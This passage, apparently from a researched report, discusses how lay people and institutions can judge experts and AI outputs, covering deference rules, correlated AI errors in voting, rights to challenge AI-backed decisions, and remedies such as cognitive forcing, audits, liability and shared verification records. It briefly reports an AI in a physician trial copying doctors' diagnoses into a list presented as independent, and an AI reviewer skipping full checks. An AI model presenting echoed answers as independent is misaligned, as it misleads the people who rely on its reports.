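Citizens then need to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. They can use literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports by scientific academies. Anderson tried this on climate change, using only what a person with a high-school education could find through a simple web search. Through Wikipedia, Anderson found a survey of research papers in which 75 percent of the papers accepted or assumed that people were warming the climate, and none rejected that view.

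Many Americans still doubted the consensus. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values. So citizens who are able to judge experts may still not do so.

These criteria work better for AI companies than for individual AI answers. A citizen can find out whether a company lets outsiders test its models and whether it responds to their criticisms. But a chatbot can respond to criticism and still be unreliable on the subject, because it can almost always produce something with the form of a proper reply. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and keeps repeating that no transitional fossils exist after a scientist has described several. Even a layperson can see that this doesn't answer the scientist. If the denier said instead that two of the fossil whales were reptiles, the claim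 would be false but would have the form of a proper reply.

Anderson's test also relied on people finding the evidence through a web search. Some searches now show an AI summary at the top of the page, so someone who wants to know whether to trust an AI may get an AI-written answer.

### When only experts can recognise experts

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, agrees that people use cues like these, and sensibly, but doubts that the cues can help anyone who starts out trusting the wrong people. Consensus, for example, is weaker evidence if scientists are copying each other. But scientists have to rely on each other to some extent, and it takes expertise to know how much is too much in a given field. People who reject climate science can therefore look at the consensus and call it groupthink. Levy thinks people mostly use the cues to extend trust from sources they already believe to new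 ones. If a person asks a chatbot which experts are reliable and believes the answer, their trust in those experts is no better founded than their trust in the chatbot.

Track records seem to let people judge experts without first trusting them, as when a driver sees that a repaired car starts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls fields like car repair "obvious" because outsiders can see whether the experts succeed, and calls fields where they can't "subtle". Outsiders can still check some subtle fields through their links to obvious ones. They can't judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A subtle field with no such link is a "cognitive island", where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen suggests that morality and art may be islands.

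Nguyen disagrees with philosophers who conclude that expert advice is useless in subjects where it takes expertise to recognize an expert. He argues that people who already have some expertise can still find others to help them. But people with poor judgment will tend to choose poor advisers, who then make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber" and thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious. The same could happen to somebody who tries several chatbots for moral advice and keeps the one that seems wisest.

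AI can also make a field easier for outsiders to judge. Nguyen lists number theory as a subtle field, in which an outsider can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. An outsider can find out whether the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A ten-year road-safety strategy has no similar test, because its results arrive late and also depend on the weather, the economy and new cars. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamp" for fields like high-end finance, where tests exist but are so difficult or obscure that outsiders can be almost as helpless as if there were none.

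### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. The main argument for this view is that mixing in the person's less reliable judgment tends to make the result less accurate. This happened in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, where physicians who weighed the AI's answer against their own did worse than if they had copied it.

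Lange nevertheless rejects the view. People may wrongly assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. Many AI systems also give fewer signs of being wrong than a human expert would, and a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons at all. Lange proposes that people defer to a proven AI by default, except in four situations:

1. The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
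2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user knows something that the AI probably did not consider.

The county planner who remembers how the county chose its forty streets has a reason of the fourth kind. The rule is sensible for professionals, but lay people often won't know whether the first two exceptions apply. Lange also thinks few current systems have earned this kind of deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. The thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that a language model counts as a credible expert only in limited circumstances.

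### 101 voters and one source

A choice that is sensible for one person may be risky if everybody makes it. Suppose 101 residents all vote yes or no on whether a lower speed limit would reduce injuries, the question has a right answer, and the majority wins. Each resident who decides alone is right 60 percent of the time, and an AI is right 90 percent of the time. The residents' and the AI's errors are all independent of one another.

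| How residents decide | Average resident is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 decide independently | 60% | 98% |
| 21 follow the AI and 80 decide independently | 66% | 93% |
| All 101 follow the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Residents split evenly among three AIs with independent errors | 90% | 97% |

Following the AI makes each resident much more likely to be right, but it makes the majority less likely to be right. Over 100 such votes, the independent residents would make about two wrong decisions and the followers about ten. When the AI is wrong, all the followers are wrong, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

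The example makes independent voting look better than it would be in practice. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors are correlated even without AI. If each voter in the example were right only 51 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 58 percent of the time, and following the AI would be much better. An AI that was right more than 98 percent of the time would beat the independent voters even at their original accuracy. Splitting the residents among three AI models would help less than it does in the table, because real models tend to make the same mistakes.

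Voters can also improve each other's judgment by arguing, which the example leaves out. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the political theorist Hélène Landemore's case that people who think differently can outperform individual experts when they deliberate together. AI could weaken this advantage if it makes people think more alike. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models make style and content more uniform, and that this reduces "epistemic friction", the contact with different views that people need in order to challenge prevailing ones.

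### Being able to challenge a decision

Many political philosophers think that citizens are entitled to reasons as well as good results, so they would not be satisfied with an AI merely because it was always right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* applies two theories to a hypothetical AI that governs people and far exceeds them in intelligence. John Rawls held that governments must be able to justify their use of power with reasons accessible to all citizens. Jürgen Habermas held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. The paper argues that the AI would fail both tests. It also describes an alternative view, that people need only be able to judge an authority's track record, not understand its reasoning.

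The first two theories don't clearly rule out ordinary technical advice from an AI. Rawls's principle is mainly about a country's constitution, so it may not require every resident to understand the statistics behind a speed limit. If it did, much of what governments already do on expert advice would be illegitimate too.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks why a government shouldn't replace voting with an AI that works out what the public wants. One of its answers is that everybody must be able to see what the rules are, and see that everybody else can too. It also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that citizens must be able to talk to the state and know what to expect from it. It distinguishes an official who gives poor or even dishonest reasons from an AI that generates a probable response. This distinction is more of an intuition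 than an argument, but it does support having an official who must explain and defend any decision based on AI advice.

Deferring to experts can make decisions harder to challenge. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, called this a dilemma because accepting what authorities say is usually rational but tends to close off debate, and telling citizens to master every complex field is no solution. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chapter by Bertsou et al. that raises a similar concern about AI. Both experts and AI promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand and question.

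A citizen can challenge a decision without being able to check it personally. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that anyone affected by an AI-backed decision should be able to find out how to challenge it, get a prompt, impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. The company that provides the AI must not decide which cases the reviewer may hear, and the reviewer must have a right to see the record.

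Suppose a resident challenges the county's speed-limit memo. A reviewer with access to the record could find out that the county chose its forty streets after an unusually bad year. Only the reviewer would need to know statistics. If the reviewer only asked the same AI again, the review might repeat the original mistake.

Some objections need no technical skill. Suppose the memo values a driver's lost hour at $20 and a serious injury at $100,000, and recommends keeping the old limit because the delays would cost more than the injuries. A resident who thinks $100,000 is far too little is making a value judgment, and Anderson points out that scientists have no special expertise in those. But residents can object to the figure only if they can see it, and an AI might put it on line 140 of a script.

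### Three possible harms

If fewer people can check what AI produces, democracy could suffer in at least three ways. People might believe more false things, those who certify AI outputs might gain too much power, and citizens might lose the ability to challenge officials. Any of these could happen without the others. In the voting example, the average resident has fewer false beliefs after starting to rely on the AI, but the majority decides wrongly more often.

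In experiments on false beliefs, AI helped people when it was accurate and misled them when it was not. These results cover individuals over short periods, so they don't show whether AI has made voters as a whole better or worse informed. There is good evidence that different models make similar errors, but the claim that a shared error has ever changed the result of a vote is conjecture.

Some evidence that certifiers can have too much influence comes from medicine. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study drugs that already looked promising, so biased research need not explain the whole gap. Still, readers who can't check a study have good reason to ask who paid for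 it.

The clearest evidence about AI concerns control over information. Anthropic, for example, decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could see. Such control gives a company influence over what people believe about its models, but this example doesn't show that the company has used that influence for political ends. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that elites could control AI without answering to anyone unless the public takes part in decisions about it, but this is a prediction.

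A related dispute is about who should decide how AI systems behave. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two objections to leaving this to experts. It might give some people illegitimate authority over others, or it might lead to illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum find the objection about coercion more promising, but list four things its defenders would have to show:

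- The way developers align an AI can really coerce its users.
- This coercion would be illegitimate.
- A democratic process could justify the coercion.
- An expert-led process could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

The first condition also helps distinguish between certifiers. An organisation that only publishes ratings doesn't coerce anyone, because people can ignore the ratings. If the law let people use only AI systems the organisation had approved, the organisation's decisions would be much closer to coercion.

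Evidence that citizens are losing the ability to challenge officials comes mostly from individual cases. Deloitte's faulty report for the Australian government was about the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers. Outsiders couldn't easily repeat the report's analysis, and a jobseeker disputing a penalty would have had the same difficulty. But the system would have been hard to challenge even if Deloitte had never used AI, so the case doesn't show that AI has made officials harder to challenge.

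To find out, researchers could compare how many people appeal against an agency's decisions, and how many succeed, before and after it adopts AI. A fall in successful appeals would be hard to interpret, because an agency that makes fewer mistakes should also lose fewer appeals. Independent experts would need to review the full record for a random sample of cases and decide them again. If the agency is making as many mistakes as before but losing fewer appeals, people have probably become less able to challenge it. AI could also make people more able to challenge decisions, since someone who could never afford a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to explain the rules and help draft an appeal.

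## What would let more people check?

Checking takes skill, time, access and equipment, and providing one does little to make up for a lack of another. For example, a free supercomputer won't help a resident who can't read code. Researchers have tried few of the possible remedies on real work.

| What is missing | Remedy | Furthest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Training in checking | Exercises with pupils and physicians |
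| Skill | Regular practice without AI | Experiments on learners |
| Skill | Answering before the AI does | Randomised trials on written cases |
| Time | Warnings about likely errors | A randomised trial on written cases |
| Time | Pay for checking, liability for not checking | Economic models |
| Access | Open data and code | Routine use in some research fields |
| Access | Shared records of who checked what | Partial versions in use, full version only proposed |
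| Equipment | Shared checking tools | Real proofs and real conference papers |
| Equipment | Public computers for checking AI | Proposed |

### Training and practice

A short course can change how people question an AI, at least for a few days. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French pupils who took a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail with 40 who did not. Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, but half of these questions left out important information. After using one of the incomplete questions, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

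The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. Pupils learned the useful skill of noticing an inadequate answer, but asking the same chatbot again doesn't verify what it said.

The evidence is weaker for professionals. A 20-hour AI course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. Older attempts to teach doctors about errors in their own thinking had mixed results, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. In one trial, mental health professionals who received training made fewer diagnostic errors, but another study found no benefit for medical students.

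Regular practice without AI makes sense because learners who let an AI do the work tend to learn less. In the earlier example, a county memo takes eight hours by hand and about 6.2 hours with AI and a proper check, so writing one memo in ten by hand would add only about 3 percent to the total time. But nobody has shown that such practice keeps professionals good at checking. It may also need feedback, because practice alone could reinforce mistakes people have picked up from AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

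### Answering before the AI does

Some people could find an error but don't look for one, because they see the AI's answer before they have thought about the question. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 people, who saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. In some versions, people saw the advice at once, with an explanation. In others, which used a technique called cognitive forcing, they had to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

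| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people with forcing seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67 percent compared with 72 percent without it.

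The participants were online workers with little reason to take care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker signs of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own work. Clinicians may therefore have less bias for forcing to correct, although Dratsch's radiologists showed plenty when reading mammograms.

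A newer trial with doctors found no advantage in answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 82 percent, and those who saw it first averaged 85 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. Answering first took about a minute longer per case.

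The trial measured average scores, so it can't show which order helps people catch more of the AI's errors. But having the doctor answer first did cause a problem, because the AI copied the doctor. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 percent when the AI did. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

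*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

The content of an interface's prompts may matter as much as making people pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but using both prompts was no better than asking about assumptions alone. For the county's memo, a good question would be what the memo assumes about how the county chose its forty streets, since the planner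 knows how they were chosen.

### Making checks quicker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation.

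Some mathematical answers can be checked very quickly, though few memos have a shortcut as good. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). If each has 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about a billion multiplications. To test a claimed answer, a checker can multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the second table and then the first, multiply the same column by the claimed answer, and compare the results. This takes about three million steps, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. Ten such tests would let a wrong answer through less than once in 1,000 times.

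Warnings can show a busy reader where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of it. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy notice. The light would also fail on errors that all three models miss, and planted errors may be easier for the models to spot than natural ones.

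### Paying people to check

An employer that can observe checking can also pay workers for it directly. In the delegation model by Huang and colleagues, the reward is γ*s*, where *s* is checking effort and γ is the rate of pay. They set γ to 0.2, which covers a fifth of the cost of checking. With this reward, more workers in the model check what they delegate, and fewer leave their employer worse off than before AI.

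In the earlier example, where working by hand costs the analyst 2, the county is worse off with AI if the analyst's verification reliability (α) is below about 0.38. With the reward, that threshold falls to about 0.34. The reward leads an analyst with an α of 0.3 to find 33 percent of the AI's errors instead of 25 percent, and the county's value rises from 6.4 to 6.7 after paying the reward. That is still less than the 6.9 it would get if the analyst worked by hand.

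The reward can also backfire because the analyst earns it only on delegated work. Suppose working by hand costs only 1 and α is again 0.3. The reward then makes the analyst switch from doing everything by hand to delegating and checking everything, which lowers the county's value from 7.2 to 6.9.

Real employers can also see approvals and hours more easily than careful reading. Paying for approvals would encourage workers to approve output without reading it carefully. Paying workers to find planted errors would be harder to game, but someone has to plant the errors and make sure they are all removed afterwards. Training may be a better use of the money. Huang and colleagues find that improving a worker's ability to check is usually a cheaper way to reach a given standard than speeding up their manual work, though they assume that both improvements cost the same per unit.

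Liability instead makes it expensive to skip a check. Catalini and colleagues want firms to bear more of the harm their unchecked AI output causes. In the earlier example, a $2,000 check would prevent $5,000 of harm, but the firm doesn't check because it would bear only 20 percent of it. It would check if it had to pay for more than 40 percent. If victims discovered only half of the errors, the firm would check only if it had to pay for more than 80 percent of the harm from the errors they discovered.

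Catalini and colleagues have not tested this economic argument. Liability is a weak incentive when harm is hard to trace. If a county kept an old speed limit because of a bad memo and a pedestrian was injured, it would be hard to trace the injury to the memo. A small firm may also be unable to pay for a large mistake.

### Recording who checked what

The county could let outsiders check the speed-limit memo by publishing the script, the collision records without personal details, and a note on how it chose the forty streets. This might take the planner a day. A statistician anywhere could then find the flaw in the 18 percent figure. But publishing the material doesn't make anyone look at it, and a second statistician can't tell what the first has already checked.

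Zong and Zhang propose a Community Verification Layer to solve this problem for research. It would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher who has checked part of a paper records the exact version and claim, what they did, how confident they are, and any conflicts of interest or use of AI.
2. They attach their evidence and label the check with one of eight levels of depth, from a note on the paper's relevance to successful use of its result. A hundred people who skimmed a paper then can't outweigh one who audited the proof.
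3. They give their judgment before seeing anyone else's. They can revise it later, but the system keeps both versions.
4. Readers see how far the checkers disagree, how deep the checks went, and which claims nobody has checked.
5. The system suggests what to check next, and who should do it.

A consortium would privately confirm each contributor's identity, but contributors could use pseudonyms in public. Other researchers could cite their checks, which would give the contributors some credit.

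The system would rank possible checks by a score:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × gain) ÷ cost

Fit is how well the task suits the person, value is how much it matters whether the claim is true, and gain is how much this kind of check would add. Suppose a researcher could spend an hour summarising a famous paper or 20 hours reproducing a neglected one. With invented scores between 0 and 1:

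| | Fit | Uncertainty | Value | Neglectedness | Independence | Gain | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the famous paper | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Reproduce the neglected paper | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.0085 |

The reproduction gets a priority more than six times higher, even though it takes 20 times as long. But errors in the scores also multiply, so overestimating all six factors by 20 percent nearly triples the priority. Zong and Zhang offer the formula as a starting point and want pilot projects to test whether its rankings predict which checks are useful.

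Parts of the system already exist. PubPeer hosts public discussion of published papers, and ResearchHub lets people offer bounties for reviews. But when reviewers choose what to read, some papers may get plenty of attention and others none. The new part is directing people to neglected claims, which depends on researchers accepting the suggestions. They already have a lot to review. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

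### Shared computers and tools

Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat checking infrastructure and "ground truth", meaning reliable data to check AI against, as public goods. Kevin Buzzard would not have had to borrow a computer from Anthropic to check its Fermat proof if a large enough public one had been available. Few other checks are limited mainly by hardware, so shared tools and test sets would probably help more people.

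In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) made one such test set by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all the reviewers together found 93. Litvak had created each of the seven missed errors by deleting information. The papers and errors are public, so anyone can test another reviewer on them, though future models may train on the answers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a reader who combines several AI reviewers must sort through all their warnings.

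Some shared tools have had larger tests. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. An assistant that cited passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their review time. Their confidence did not rise significantly, whereas the puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's experiment became more confident. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes AI reviews of submissions to the AAAI-26 conference. Survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on six of nine criteria, but 49.4 percent said the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.

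### More checkers or more accountable ones

A county could keep a few checkers and make it easier to tell how well they work, instead of creating more. Suppose its staff produce 1,000 AI-written memos a year, each takes five hours to check, and 100 contain a serious error. Rechecking 50 at random would take 250 hours and find about five bad memos. The county could then estimate that between 3 and 22 percent of its memos have serious errors, but about 95 bad memos would remain among those it didn't recheck.

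Random audits can also discourage people from skipping checks. If an employee who skips a five-hour check has a 5 percent chance of being audited, the penalty must be equivalent to more than 100 hours of work to outweigh the time saved. A penalty that large is harsh, and it works only if the auditor can tell whether the employee did the check.

Training would improve the memos themselves. A two-hour course for forty employees would take 80 hours of their time, and if it raised the share of errors they catch from 50 to 60 percent, they would catch ten more bad memos. No trial has shown that a short course can do this, whereas the benefit of a random sample follows from simple statistics. The county could use audits to test whether its training works.

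Rival reviewers have a reason to look for faults. A pedestrians' charity and a drivers' association would probably examine different parts of the speed-limit memo, each looking hard for mistakes that favour the other side. The council would still have to decide which objections were right, and people who read AI debates were only slightly better than chance at that. Residents without an organised group would have nobody to review the memo on their behalf.

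Error rates are easy to publish once someone has measured them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students classify made-up tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its errors than students who were told that it was right 80 percent of the time. In a later experiment, on a task that was easy to do alone, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people working without AI.

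A published error rate can also help a reviewer decide how much to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that looked for wrong figures in drafts about companies' accounts. When the error rate was 5 percent, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it meant an expected loss of 30 minutes. The AI checked every line in 54 percent of these reviews. In one part of the test, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times that it looked up a line that exposed the error, and its misses came from not looking up such a line. The test did not include people, who might behave differently.

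Audits and published error rates work best for outputs that many people share or that an office produces in bulk. They do less for a tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease, because an overall rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. A link to the exact clause of the housing law would help more, if the tenant opens and understands it.
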